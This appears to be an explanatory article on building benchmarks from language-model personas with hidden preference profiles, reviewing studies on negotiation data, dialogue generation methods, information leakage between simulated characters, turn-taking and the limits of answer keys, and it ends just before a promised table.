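# Synthetic group dialogues from language-model personas with known preference profiles

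## Why researchers simulate groups whose preferences are known

A synthetic group dialogue is a conversation in which language models play every member of a group. Before it starts, a researcher gives each model a description of the person it will play and a list of what that person wants, refuses or cares about most. A different AI system then reads the conversation, or takes part in it, and tries to work out what is on the lists. The researcher can easily check its answers against the lists. Researchers mainly use these dialogues to test assistants that help groups decide things such as where to eat or when to meet.

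Suppose four friends are planning a trip in a group chat. Three of them talk freely about beaches, museums and flight times. The fourth cares only about cost but never says so. He calls an expensive hotel "a bit far out", suggests driving instead of flying, and otherwise goes along with the rest. An assistant that has to propose a plan for all four needs to work out that he objected to the hotel's price, not its location.

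If an assistant reads a group chat and reports that one member cares about location, the chat alone can't show that the report is wrong. Nobody recorded what he wanted, and an outside reader who labels the chat has only the same messages. Lim, Sato and colleagues (2026) faced this limit in *Can large language models interpret unstructured chat data on dynamic group decision-making*. They studied 47 real chats from LINE, Japan's most widely used messaging app, in which groups of three to five friends picked a restaurant. The groups then had to eat there and send in photographs and transaction records. Experts in travel behaviour labelled the chats, and GPT-5, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, tried to reproduce the labels. On the F1 score, where 1 means full agreement and both missed and invented answers lower it, GPT-5 reached 0.95 on which restaurant the group chose, 0.82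 on how each friend felt about each restaurant, and about 0.38 on their reasons.

A receipt can confirm the label for the chosen restaurant. The labels for feelings and reasons rest only on the annotators' reading, so Lim and colleagues treat the score on those items as agreement with human judgement. A score of 0.38 may mean that GPT-5 misread the friends or that the annotators did, and the data can't show which. One of the annotators' categories covers restaurants that a person accepts because everyone can live with them, and GPT-5 matched 36.7% of those labels. Annotators could easily apply that label to the friend who minds the price but doesn't say so. The label would then be wrong, and an assistant that recognised his objection would score lower for it.

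### Asking the participants

Researchers have three ways to get a better record of group members' preferences to check results against. They can ask real participants what they wanted, pay people to play a game with assigned priorities, or assign preferences to language-model personas.

The obvious way to learn what group members prefer is to ask them, but this is slow because researchers have to recruit whole groups, get them to hold a real conversation and then question every member. The answers also have gaps. Lubos, Tran and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards LLM-Enhanced Group Recommender Systems* that group decisions often rest on private matters that people don't want to share, such as their physical condition when the group is planning a round trip. They also describe members with hidden agendas, who withhold or distort their preferences to steer the group. They are writing about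 what people tell the group or its software, but the same motives could affect answers to a questionnaire, especially if friends might see them. Honest people leave things out too, because they seldom remember every relevant preference when asked.

So a self-report records what a person could put into words and was willing to admit, but it is still the only one of the three labels that is about what somebody really wants.

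### Assigned priorities in negotiation games

In a negotiation game, the rules fix what each player should want, so the researcher doesn't have to ask them. In *CaSiNo*, Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) paired crowdworkers as campsite neighbours and had them divide nine extra packages, three each of food, water and firewood. Each player got a random ranking of the three goods, with a package worth 5 points for the top good, 4 for the second and 3 for the third. Players made up their own reasons for these priorities (one group needed water because it liked to go on runs) and then bargained in free text. Over a month, 846 people produced 1,030 dialogues.

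Each player earned $2 for about 20 minutes, plus 8.33 cents a point. Base pay for the finished corpus comes to a modest $4,120, but it covered only two-person conversations about three goods. A package of the top good earned a player about 17 cents more than a package of the bottom one, so the preference label reflects a small cash incentive. Someone who loves campfires may have had to argue for water. The designers tried to weaken the influence of personal preferences by telling players that the campsite already supplied the basics. They also showed everyone a training video that encouraged them to discuss their preferences and needs, which probably made the players more forthcoming than friends in a chat.

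Negotiation researchers use the name opponent modelling for the task of inferring what the other side wants, and in games like this one it means inferring the order in which a negotiator ranks the issues. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Negotiate! A Survey of Negotiation Dialogue Systems*, trace it from a simple counting method of 2015 through hand-written rules in 2018. The next step was a trained model. Chawla, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Opponent Modeling in Negotiation Dialogues by Related Data Adaptation*, built one that reads an unfinished CaSiNo dialogue and ranks the three goods as the other player ranks them. It gives each good a score between 0 and 1. In training, it incurs a penalty for every pair of goods in which the more important one does not lead by at least 0.3:

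penalty = max(0, 0.3 − (score of the more important good − score of the less important good))

This training needs only the assigned order, while earlier methods required people to label individual utterances by hand. Each dialogue also yields two test cases, one from each player's perspective.

After five utterances from the opponent, the best version got the whole order right in 63.6% of cases and the top priority right in 82.8%. Random guessing got the whole order right 16.5% of the time, as expected with six possible orders. Even one of the paper's authors, who knew the game well, got only 75% of the orders right in a test on 100 dialogues, against 66% for the model. Some dialogues revealed little because the players spent the early turns on small talk. In others, players hinted at a preference only in reply to something their partner had said, or gave up a good they needed out of sympathy.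 The human reader did better than the model on these dialogues.

The model was also more accurate when the two players competed for the same goods, getting 68.8% of the orders right, than when their priorities fitted together, where it got 60.3%. Chawla and colleagues had expected this, because competing players state more preferences and make more offers. Accuracy therefore depended on how much the players said, which matters a good deal when the players are language models and the researcher controls how much they talk.

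Later papers tested newer models. In *Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?* (2024), GPT-4 inferred a partner's priorities better than the other models tested. All of the models were poor at predicting the partner's subjective ratings, such as satisfaction with the deal and liking for the other side. GPT-4 did best on these, with a correlation of only 0.39, and often predicted neutral or mild liking when the partner reported strong liking. A system can therefore do well on assigned labels but badly on self-reported ones. *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (2026) repeats the 2022 test with a prompted 70-billion-parameter model, which beat a word-count baseline but fell well below both the trained 2022 models and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the task. None of these models is close to the strongest systems of 2026, so the result mostly shows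 how much training on the same game helps.

Nearly all of this work concerns pairs. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) extends the task to several negotiators, but data from human groups are scarce. Of the fifteen corpora that Zhan and colleagues tabulate, four have more than two parties. Together, those four contain 566 dialogues, 500 of them about a puzzle game.

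### Profiles assigned to language models

One way around the shortage is to replace human players with language models. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2023), language models play the stakeholders in a negotiation game, each with its own payoffs. The researchers had every player guess which option each other party preferred on each issue. GPT-4 guessed correctly 61% of the time and GPT-3.5 did so 42% of the time.

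The same idea works without a formal game. A *simulated participant* is a language model instructed to speak as one member of a group. Its *persona* describes the person it plays, such as their role, age and manner. Its *preference profile* is a structured list of what the participant wants, refuses or cares about most. Its *stakes* are what the participant stands to gain or lose from each possible group decision. A *disclosure rule* specifies when and how the model may reveal its preferences. For example, the persona for the fourth friend on the trip might be a graduate student who jokes a lot. His profile would rank cost far above everything else, his stakes might be that the expensive hotel uses up his savings, and his disclosure rule would be never to mention money.

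The basic test then has four steps:

1. The researcher draws a preference profile for each participant.
2. Language models generate a dialogue from the personas, profiles and disclosure rules.
3. The *tested system*, which never sees the profiles, returns an estimate of what each participant wants.
4. The researcher scores each estimate against that participant's profile, which serves as the *ground truth*, the answer that counts as correct.

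Scoring each participant separately reveals failures that an average can hide. In a group of four friends, an assistant might identify the preferences of the three talkative ones perfectly and get the fourth's entirely wrong. Its average score would be 75%, which looks respectable, even though it failed on the one person whose preferences were hard to infer.

Researchers can test a system on *passive inference*, where it works from a finished transcript, or on *elicitation*, where it finds out preferences by asking questions during the conversation. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests elicitation with a single simulated user. In its question-answering task, GPT-4o plays a user with one to three fixed preferences, who answers truthfully but volunteers nothing. The assistant asks one question per turn, for at most ten turns, and drafts a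 recommendation after each reply. A separate model judges whether the draft respects every preference. Across this task and two others, success rates ranged from 32% to 98%, depending on the task, the topic and the number of hidden preferences.

The order of the questions affected how many a model needed to uncover a user's preferences. One simulated user wanted restaurants in Mumbai and avoided spicy food. GPT-4o-mini started with broad questions and reached dietary restrictions on its third. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller open model, asked about regional dishes and festivals first and needed five questions. A real person might have mentioned avoiding spicy food without being asked, or lost patience with the questions about festivals. Benchmarks such as GroupTravelBench apply hidden preferences to whole groups.

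Most of the cost of such a test is model calls, and a researcher can generate a thousand new groups without recruiting anyone. Each preference label is exact because the researcher wrote it, but it describes an instruction to a model rather than a preference that a person held.

### Synthetic employees and the meeting scheduler

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Collective Decision-Making* (Papachristou, Yang and Hsu, 2023) is an early example of using synthetic profiles to test a group assistant. The researchers wanted to test an assistant that finds meeting times, but the user study of an earlier scheduler, Calendar.help, had taken 18 months, so they used a fictional medical start-up with 34 employees. Each employee had a name, role, manager, seniority level, list of responsibilities and schedule preferences. Only the preferences were private. The chief executive, for example, preferred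 morning meetings and kept her afternoons for deep work.

Language models played the employees, and the assistant ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model of the time. In each round, every employee had a private conversation with the assistant, which summarized it as a short list of preferences. The assistant then proposed two to four options and rated each from 0 to 3 for every employee, based on how many of that employee's listed preferences it met. Papachristou and colleagues ran 120 meeting scenarios with three to five employees, usually over four rounds. With five employees and two options per round, the final proposal met at least one listed preference for 65% of the employees, compared with 36% with a single round of conversation.

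These figures are weaker evidence about inference than they seem, because the assistant rated its proposals against the preferences it had extracted from the conversations, not against the profiles. If it missed the chief executive's preference about afternoons, its score did not drop. The study had the exact profiles but didn't use them to check what the assistant had understood. When the researchers skipped the conversations and gave the written preferences directly to the module that proposes times, a single round satisfied 49% of members instead of 36%. Some of that gap could be information lost in the conversations, but the two figures are based on different lists of preferences, so it is hard to be sure. Each employee also spoke to the assistant alone, so there was no group conversation to infer preferences from.

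For one part of their study, Papachristou and colleagues had 45 employees of a technology company judge a simulated meeting from the position of one of its members. The employees gave the options an average rating of 3.51 out of 5 for taking that member's preferences into account. They interpreted the same written preferences differently, so they disagreed about whether a given option satisfied a member. Papachristou and colleagues published the study in the *Proceedings of the ACM on Human-Computer Interaction* in October 2025.

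*I Want It That Way* (2023), a related scheduling project, uses GPT-4 to invent an organisation of 32 employees in four teams, but takes the scheduling preferences from a diary study with real people. The researchers turned each real preference into three new ones by filling in other days, names and meetings. This keeps private calendars out of the data while still basing the preferences on ones that people actually had.

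Papachristou and colleagues list several ways their simulated employees fall short of real ones. Real people change their minds, get tired, worry about who will see what they say, and sometimes misstate their preferences to get a better outcome. Each of these makes a person's preferences harder to infer. If simulated participants do none of them, a system will score higher on simulated dialogues than on comparable human ones. This difference is called *inflation*, and there is some evidence for it. When, then, does accuracy on simulated dialogues predict accuracy with people?

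## Experiments on ways to generate a group conversation

The same four profiles can produce quite different conversations, depending on whether the model that writes a message is given the other participants' preferences.

The method that needs the least compute is to give one model every profile and have it write the whole conversation in one pass. In the example of the four friends planning a trip, one friend cares only about cost but never says so. Because his budget is in the model's prompt, the model might have Maya, another of the friends, open by suggesting a hostel "so nobody has to stretch", and have the group agree within six messages, even though the others had no reason to think money was tight.

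Alternatively, the researcher can call the model once per message and still include every profile in the prompt. Suppose the fourth friend has just called a hotel "a bit far out". His budget is in the prompt when the model writes Maya's reply, so she may suggest somewhere cheaper, even though he complained only about the distance.

Researchers can also run a separate model instance for each friend and give it only that friend's profile and the public chat. When the fourth friend makes the excuse that a hotel is "a bit far out", Maya's instance responds to the message by suggesting an equally expensive hotel by the station, so the fourth friend has to find another excuse.

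These differences matter for scoring. If his hidden profile shapes what Maya says, a tested system can pick up his budget from her messages. In a real group, Maya wouldn't know his budget and an assistant wouldn't get this help, so the score on the simulated chat would be too high.

Benchmark designers still use both single-model and mixed methods. *MuPPET* (2026), a privacy test for workplace assistants, has one model write a whole group chat that must lead to a known summary. *GroupMemBench* (2026), a test of memory for group chats, uses a graph of topics, project phases and users to determine who writes to whom, and GPT-5 then writes the message. *SPASM* (2026) includes a proof that generation with separate settings for each role can reproduce anything a single pass can, since a researcher may give every role the same settings. The paper notes that this doesn't show the resulting data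 are better.

### One pass or turn by turn

Penzo, Guerini and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop the Multi-Party!*, compared writing conversations in one pass with writing them turn by turn. They chose 38 divisive topics, such as the death penalty and gun ownership, and wrote a progressive and a conservative statement on each. Every conversation had to have 4 to 6 speakers, 15 messages of at most 50 words each, and a set number of speakers for and against the statement. Each message also had to name the people it was addressed to. The 76 statements, six splits of opinion, three versions of the prompt and 75 repeats gave 102,600 conversations per model and method.

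In the turn-by-turn version, a single model first invented the speakers and gave each a stance. It then alternated between choosing who would address whom and writing the message. It had access to all the stances throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how separate agents would perform.

The four models were small open ones with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The share of conversations that met every constraint was:

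| Model | One pass | Turn by turn |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 20.3% | 77.7% |
| Llama 3.1 | 15.2% | 66.5% |
| OLMo 2 | 0.04% | 19.4% |
| Ministral | 4.3% | 0.9% |

When Llama and Qwen wrote a whole conversation in one pass, they mostly got the number of speakers and the split of opinion wrong. Llama produced the right number of speakers in 29.6% of one-pass conversations and 97.0% of turn-by-turn ones. In a preference benchmark, too few speakers would leave the researcher with profiles for people who never appear in the chat. Working turn by turn doesn't help every model. Ministral rarely kept to the required output format with either method, and only 1% of its turn-by-turn conversations had the right split of opinion.

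Turn-by-turn writing was also slow. Qwen needed 8,824 minutes for the full set, compared with 1,128 minutes in one pass. A researcher who discards the failures would therefore get about 18 valid conversations a minute from Qwen in one pass and about 9 turn by turn. For Llama, the figures are roughly 10 and 6. So if a program can check the constraints, the higher success rate is a weak reason to choose turn-by-turn writing, and the quality of the conversations has to justify it.

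The quality results are mixed. Penzo and colleagues analysed the valid conversations from Llama and Qwen. They measured repetition rate, which is how often the same word sequences recur across conversations on a topic. Generating conversations turn by turn instead of in one pass lowered this rate from 18.1 to 11.1 for Llama and from 14.4 to 13.4 for Qwen. The closest-matching messages in different conversations also shared less wording. Llama's average message grew from 12 words to 27.

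A third measure, which Penzo and colleagues call semantic coherence, rose slightly, from 0.606 to 0.636 for Llama and from 0.588 to 0.604 for Qwen. They count this as an improvement, but the measure compares the meaning of messages in different conversations on the same topic, so a higher score could also mean that the speakers make the same points every time in different words. That would be a drawback in a preference benchmark, which needs speakers who differ.

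Penzo and colleagues drew a network of who addressed whom in each synthetic conversation and compared these with networks from 13,714 real chats of the same size on a forum about Ubuntu software problems. With both generation methods, the typical synthetic speaker addressed more people, had more back-and-forth exchanges, and belonged to more trios in which everyone interacted. It's hard to say whether this makes the conversations more realistic, because the prompts asked for variety in the number of addressees, while people on a help forum mostly answer one person's question. Such datasets also often record only explicit replies.

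Two annotators then rated 96 conversations from 1 to 5 on six qualities, and neither method was better overall. One-pass conversations scored higher for naturalness (4.46 against 4.29 for Llama, and 4.33 against 4.00 for Qwen), but these scores mean little because the annotators agreed on them no more than chance would predict (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.00, where 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed well, at 0.81, on whether speakers kept to their assigned stance. Llama did better on this in one pass and Qwen did better turn by turn, but each group had only 24 conversations. When OpenAI's o3-mini rated 800 conversations for the same quality, both models did better in one pass (4.15 against 3.76 for Llama, and 3.99 against 3.64 for Qwen). Turn-by-turn writing may therefore start with the right set of speakers but let them drift from their assigned stances later.

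All four models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones, so the exact rates are out of date. A stance also contains much less information than a preference profile. It is only the side a speaker takes on one statement, and a debater normally announces it, whereas a profile may rank several things that the speaker would rather not discuss.

### Scripts and separate agents

The idea that one author with full knowledge writes unrealistic conversations goes back to early work on social simulation. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) ran 90 social scenarios in three ways, each scenario with two characters who had private goals. In the first, a single model knew both characters' goals and secrets and wrote the whole script. In the second, two agents each knew only their own character's goals and secrets. In the third, the two agents could also see each other's.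 GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B, both long superseded, played the characters, and GPT-4 scored how well the characters achieved their goals.

The scripts scored significantly higher than the conversations between agents with private information. Human raters also found the scripts more natural, because the agents were wordy and repeated themselves. Letting the agents see each other's private information didn't seem to make them sound more natural, which suggests that the scripts sounded more natural because each had a single author.

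Two of the tasks show how the scripts succeeded. In one, two strangers at a party, each with a private list of friends, try to find out whether they have a friend in common. On average, the shared friend's name first came up 13% of the way through the conversation in the scripts and 39% of the way through between separate agents. The script's author could see both lists, so a character "guessed" the right name. In the other task, a buyer and a seller haggle over a product. The scripts ended in a sale 94% of the time, compared with 30% for the separate agents. Agents that could see each other's goals did about as well as the scripts at finding the friend but significantly worse at haggling. Full knowledge therefore explains the first result, while the second seems to come from the author steering both sides towards a deal.

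Zhou and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 on 1,252 scripts and had it play separate agents again. It now sounded as natural as the scripts and closed 93% of sales, largely by being agreeable. It barely improved at finding the mutual friend, because it had learned to name people early, which doesn't work when an agent can't see the other agent's list.

These experiments covered only pairs, but both problems would affect group dialogues about preferences. When characters guess each other's needs, details of one person's hidden profile appear in everyone's messages. Characters who agree too easily also raise fewer objections, which are often the best evidence of what someone wants.

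Using separate agents doesn't by itself make a conversation realistic. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang et al., 2026) compared synthetic counselling conversations with 1,300 real peer-support chats. The person seeking help ended in a positive mood in 67.3% of the real chats, 60.8% of the conversations generated in one pass, and 19.5% of those generated by separate patient and counsellor agents. The patient's mood never changed in 43.7% of the separate-agent conversations, compared with 0.8% of the real chats.

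Gong and colleagues also measured how much each speaker responds to the other. They used conditional mutual information,

I(X<sub>t</sub> ; Y<sub>t+1</sub> | Y<sub>t</sub>),

where X<sub>t</sub> is the emotion or strategy in the counsellor's message, Y<sub>t</sub> is the patient's distress just before it, and Y<sub>t+1</sub> is the distress just after. The result, in bits, is how much the counsellor's message helps to predict the patient's next state once the current state is known. Two speakers can seem to respond to each other merely because both grow more cheerful towards the end, so the researchers corrected for the stage of the conversation.

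The counsellor's emotion carried 0.019 bits in the real chats and 0.001 bits in one-pass conversations by GPT-4o. Instructions that asked for more responsive speakers raised the GPT-4o figure only to 0.002 bits. All eight synthetic collections in the study, whether by one author or by separate agents, fell significantly short of the real chats on this measure. Even with the better models GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the extra instructions closed less than 15% of the gap.

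This evidence comes from two-person counselling, and a model supplied the emotion labels. It is still relevant to inferring preferences, because people often reveal a preference only in response to something. In the CaSiNo negotiations, some players hinted at what they needed only when their partner's remark prompted them to. Simulated speakers who respond less to each other would probably produce fewer such hints.

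### Characters who use what they can't know

A researcher who wants the control that comes with using a single model might keep every profile in the prompt and tell the model that Maya doesn't know about the budget. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tests whether models can follow this kind of instruction. In one scene, a character who doesn't know Spanish overhears two mechanics talking in Spanish about a mirror hidden in a warehouse. A companion then asks the character what the mechanics were saying. The model understands Spanish but is supposed to answer as someone who doesn't.

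Each of the 480 scenes has a twin that differs only in the hidden object and place. Zhang used the twins to correct for lucky guesses:

net use = share of replies that name the scene's own hidden fact − share that name the twin's hidden fact

Net use is 100 percentage points if every reply gives the secret away and about zero if the characters only guess.

Across 11 open models, net use was 67 points for speech in a language the character didn't know and 72 points for speech the character couldn't hear. In a second set of scenes, net use was also 72 points for private messages the character couldn't access, which is probably the closest case to a hidden preference profile. Most of the models could correctly state what the character had perceived when Zhang asked them directly, but they still used the information the character lacked when they spoke in character.

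The secret affected the characters' decisions as well as their words. When they had to choose one of two places to search, changing the secret shifted their choice by 49 to 63 points. In the trip chat, Maya might keep proposing cheap hotels without ever mentioning the fourth friend's budget, and a check for forbidden words would miss this.

Most of the leading proprietary models did much better. Zhang tested six of them on speech that the character couldn't hear or understand. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 had a net use of at most 1 point, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed below 10. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 26 points in one of the main tests, but this fell to 3 when it reasoned for longer.

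Good behaviour could also depend on trivial details of the prompt. Changing only the layout of the scene description raised the score of Gemma-4-31B, an open model, from 0 to 62 points. When Zhang changed the system prompt, character sheet, layout and question together, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 0.5 to 13. The scores of the other four proprietary models hardly changed. A researcher who relies on a model to keep secrets would therefore have to retest it with the exact prompt used to generate the dialogues.

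Zhang tried several remedies on the open models:

- A rule that the character knows only what it could perceive and understand lowered net use by about 20 points, from a starting level above 80.
- Asking the model to list what the character can perceive, and then answer from the list, cut net use by 65% on average. It failed when the list itself contained the secret, as 91% of one model's lists did for speech in an unknown language.
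- Having the model filter the scene before answering also removed facts that the character was allowed to use. For private messages that the character could read, use of the content fell by 41 points.
- A filter outside the model worked best. A program replaced each inaccessible event with what the character could observe, such as "Alex appears to put something away." Average net use fell from 61 points to zero, and characters still used the facts they were allowed to know.

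Running a separate instance for each participant applies the external filter to preference profiles, but the researcher must also apply it to all other private information. If an assistant asks the fourth friend about his budget in a private message, for example, the program must keep his answer out of the other instances' chat history. Zhang's scenes were short and held only one secret each, so nobody yet knows how often private information would leak in a long group chat with several profiles.

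Separate instances can't remove what the underlying model learned in training. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, told simulated survey respondents that they had never heard of an obscure product or organisation, then had them rate it from 1 to 7. The respondents also rated an invented item with a similar name, such as "Psyllyer humb" for psyllium husk, a food supplement. When asked, the respondents never claimed to know the real items. Yet they rated real items with a good record 0.32 points higher than the invented ones, averaged over 88 pairs and five versions of GPT and Gemini.

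The effect is small, and the invented names may differ from the real ones in ways that the matching did not account for. But the effect could make a preference label less accurate. A simulated traveller who has supposedly never heard of a museum may prefer it because the model was trained on positive descriptions of it, even though nothing in the traveller's profile explains the choice.

### Deciding who speaks next

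When one model writes the whole conversation, it also decides who speaks, but separate agents need a rule for taking turns. The simplest is round robin, in which participants speak in a fixed order. Kikuta (2026), in *AI Tour Meeting*, built a tool in which simulated travellers plan a trip together. The researcher can choose round robin, a random order, a facilitator who picks each speaker, or a rule that lets the current speaker name the next one. Another setting lets participants pass.

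Even a fixed order can affect the outcome. Kikuta set up 50 three-person meetings at each of three levels of conflict, and ran each one three times so that everyone spoke in every position. The order made no significant difference when the travellers wanted similar things, but when their preferences conflicted, the group accepted proposals from the second and third speakers significantly more often than those from the first. Kikuta suggests that later speakers could draw on the reactions to earlier proposals. When the group did accept a first speaker's proposal, that speaker had usually asked the others what they wanted before making it. A researcher who always puts the same kind of participant first would make that participant look less persuasive, or more inquisitive, than the persona was meant to be.

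Letting speakers name their successor is closer to real conversation, but people seldom name who should speak next. In *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied human group chats in which only about 5% of messages were addressed to a particular person, and anyone could answer the rest. The researchers asked language models to predict the next speaker from the last five messages. GPT-4o was right 69.7% of the time after a message to a particular person, but only 12.1% of the time after an open message, which is about as good as a random guess.

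Liu and colleagues concluded that the decision to speak depends on thoughts that don't appear in the chat. They had 24 people hold group chats and then explain, message by message, why they had spoken or kept quiet. They most often cited how relevant the conversation was to their own knowledge or experience. People also spoke to fill a gap in what the group knew, and stayed quiet to let others speak.

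They turned these reasons into a motivation score. After each message, every simulated participant forms a few private thoughts, and a model rates from 1 to 5 how strongly the participant would want to express each one. The program averages the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each, and multiplies the result by 1.02 for every turn since the participant last spoke. If the floor is open, the participant with the highest-scoring thought speaks, provided the score is above a threshold. A participant with a high enough score can also interrupt when somebody else has been asked a question.

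Ten people compared simulated four-person chats produced by the motivation method with chats in which a trained GPT-3.5 model predicted the next speaker, and they preferred the motivation method 82% of the time. The comparison doesn't isolate turn-taking, however, because the two versions also differed in what the simulated participants said. Participants expressed the thoughts they had formed in the motivation version but wrote from a fixed persona in the other.

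Other simulations use variants of the same idea. In *Who Speaks Next?* (2024), agents in a murder mystery game choose whether to speak or listen and rate the importance of their contribution from 0 to 9. *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026), a jury simulation, has a model pick each speaker and ensures that the lone dissenter gets a turn. *PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a negotiation benchmark, uses separate agents with private rankings, as GroupTravelBench does with travellers. The most motivated participant speaks next.

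*Think-Before-Speak* (Yang, Lee et al., 2026) studied how much the rule for choosing the next speaker matters. In its simulated town hall debates about compulsory solar panels, every agent privately assessed the discussion before each message and decided whether it wanted to speak. Under one rule, the agents spoke in rotation. Under the other, the turn went to the willing agent with the shortest estimated thinking time. Agents were more likely to want to speak when they disagreed with what they had heard, and less likely when they expected disapproval. Once an agent wanted to speak, these private assessments had little effect on whether it got a turn. The rule had a much larger effect, as a willing agent's odds of getting a turn were 3.3 times higher when agents could volunteer than when they spoke in rotation.

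The rule for choosing the next speaker helps determine how much evidence a preference benchmark's chat contains about each person. In a round robin with 15 messages, the fourth friend speaks three or four times even if he would rather stay quiet, as people in real groups sometimes do. With a motivation score, he might speak only once. If the score also takes his profile into account, he may join in whenever someone mentions a price, and a tested system could infer his priority just from when he speaks.

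## What an exact answer key does and does not establish

Suppose a tested system reads the trip chat and reports that the fourth friend cares most about location. His profile ranks cost first, so the answer counts as wrong, but the score doesn't show why. The system may have missed a clear hint. The model playing him may have failed to follow its instructions and argued for a central hotel, or the chat may have contained no sign that he cared about cost.

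The profile is exact only about what the researcher told the model to want, which can differ from three other kinds of preference:

- The *assigned* preference is the one in the profile. The fourth friend cares about cost.
- The *acted-on* preference is the one that explains what the participant does. If the model playing him keeps pushing for a sea view, he is acting on a wish that the researcher never gave him.
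- The *expressed* preference is the one that a careful reader could recover from the text. If he only ever calls hotels "a bit far out", he has expressed a concern about distance.
- The *revised* preference is the one he holds after the others have talked to him. If Maya offers to split a room, he may come to want the hotel he objected to.

### Participants who don't follow their profiles

Mehri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI*, tested how well five open models followed instructions when they played customers of airlines, shops and travel services. The researchers split each customer's instructions into parts, and a language model checked every part after each turn. On average, the simulators failed on roughly 10% to 40% of the parts, depending on the model and the task.

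The simulators expressed between 74% and 100% of their assigned preferences, but kept only 18% to 66% of their rules about how to behave, such as being a private person who reveals little. Disclosure rules are of this kind, so a simulated friend told never to mention money may mention it anyway. The scoring explains part of the difference, because a simulator failed a behaviour rule if it broke it once, but passed a preference if it expressed it once. The checking model was also less reliable on behaviour rules, where it agreed with human annotators 73% of the time, compared with 89% for preferences.

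Better methods reduce these errors. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026), a simulator built on a large open model failed 137 of 500 tasks with ordinary prompting and 34 with an improved method. In *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), a test of coding assistants, human annotators found no fault with the simulated user in 82.5% of dialogues, and in 97.5% when a step was added to revise its messages. But a user who wants a bug fixed has a definite goal. It may be harder to maintain a quiet dislike of spending through a long group chat. The simulated debaters that Penzo and colleagues studied sometimes drifted from their assigned stances.

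If one participant in ten acts on a different priority from the assigned one, a system that reads everyone's behaviour perfectly will score only about 90%.

### Preferences that the text doesn't reveal

A participant can follow its profile faithfully and still leave part of it out of the conversation. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) describes an automatic check that the simulated user had mentioned everything in its instructions. In 10 of 37 simulations, the check failed because mentioning some item would have made the dialogue unnatural. The researchers reran failed simulations until they passed. Rerunning suits a test of whether an assistant can carry out a full request, but in a preference benchmark it would discard conversations in which participants don't mention all their preferences.

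Another option is to score only what participants expressed. In *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026), GPT-4 lists the preferences mentioned in a conversation, and the person who took part confirms or corrects the list. Every item on such a key can be recovered from the conversation, but the key leaves out the fourth friend's concern about cost, the preference the assistant most needs to find.

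Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Alignment*, measured how much missing information lowers a score. They planted hidden disagreements between two simulated colleagues and did not let the two debate them openly. In the paper's main example, a technical lead tells an engineer to learn Torch. The lead means an old version that the client uses, but the engineer studies the modern PyTorch, and neither notices the mismatch. The tested system had to write multiple-choice questions that the two colleagues would answer differently.

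GPT-5.4, the best of nine models, reached an F1 score of 49.5% when given the conversation and the colleagues' public roles, and 82.0% when also given their private goals and assumptions. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, rose from 28.0% to 75.8% with the same private information, far above GPT-5.4's score without it. Most of the lost points therefore came from missing information. Some came from a lack of skill, since training on the task raised Qwen3-8B to 51.8% without any private information. The 82.0% isn't a realistic target for a system that sees only the conversation, because the private notes come close to revealing the answer.

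For any transcript, there is a limit to how well a reader can do. Imagine that many simulated participants produce exactly the fourth friend's messages, and that 60% of them have cost as their top priority while 40% get carsick on long transfers. (These numbers are invented.) The best possible answer is "cost", and it is wrong 40% of the time. In general,

highest possible accuracy = average over transcripts of the probability of the most likely profile, given the transcript.

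A dialogue may not fully reveal its personas' preferences, so even the best possible reader could make some errors. Any further errors a system makes come from poor inference. With an open model, a researcher could in principle estimate the unavoidable error by calculating how probable the same messages would be under other profiles.

### Preferences that change during the conversation

In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026), pairs of real participants and an AI agent discussed a fictional school's problems. Each person had a preference that they were told not to state openly but could revise during the discussion. An answer key written before such a discussion may record only each person's starting preference. In PROMEDIATE, the negotiation benchmark by Liu and colleagues, participants also introduce options that weren't on the original list, and some shifts in preference are too subtle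 to measure precisely. Some benchmarks update each participant's preference table after a compromise.

Even then, the final decision doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind. The fourth friend may accept the hotel because Maya's offer makes it affordable, or because he is tired of arguing. His preference has changed only in the first case, but his last message might be "fine by me" in both.

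One solution is to plan the changes in advance. Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, wrote them into long series of conversations between a simulated user and an assistant. In one series, the user starts out with a taste for savoury food. Some conversations later she brings up visits to bakeries in her area, and by the end she tells the assistant that she now likes sweet things too. The key labels her preference as established, then uncertain, then revised. Human readers chose from four replies, two of which suited the current state, and picked a suitable one 92% of the time, so they could mostly infer the labels from the text.

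Eight language models did nearly as well at this choice, picking a suitable reply 83.5% of the time after a preference changed. When they wrote their own replies, only 47.9% were suitable, mostly because they kept acting on the old preference. An assistant that scores well at recognising a changed preference may therefore still fail to act on it.

### How openness hides differences in skill

Even if every participant follows its profile and nobody changes their mind, the score depends on how openly they speak. A simple model with invented numbers shows how much. Suppose that a participant states its top priority openly with probability *e*, and that the tested system always understands an open statement. Otherwise, the system has to rely on hints and is right with probability *g*. Then

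accuracy = *e* + (1 − *e*)*g*.

Here *e* measures explicitness and *g* measures skill at reading hints. The table compares two systems on a set of open dialogues and a set of reserved ones.

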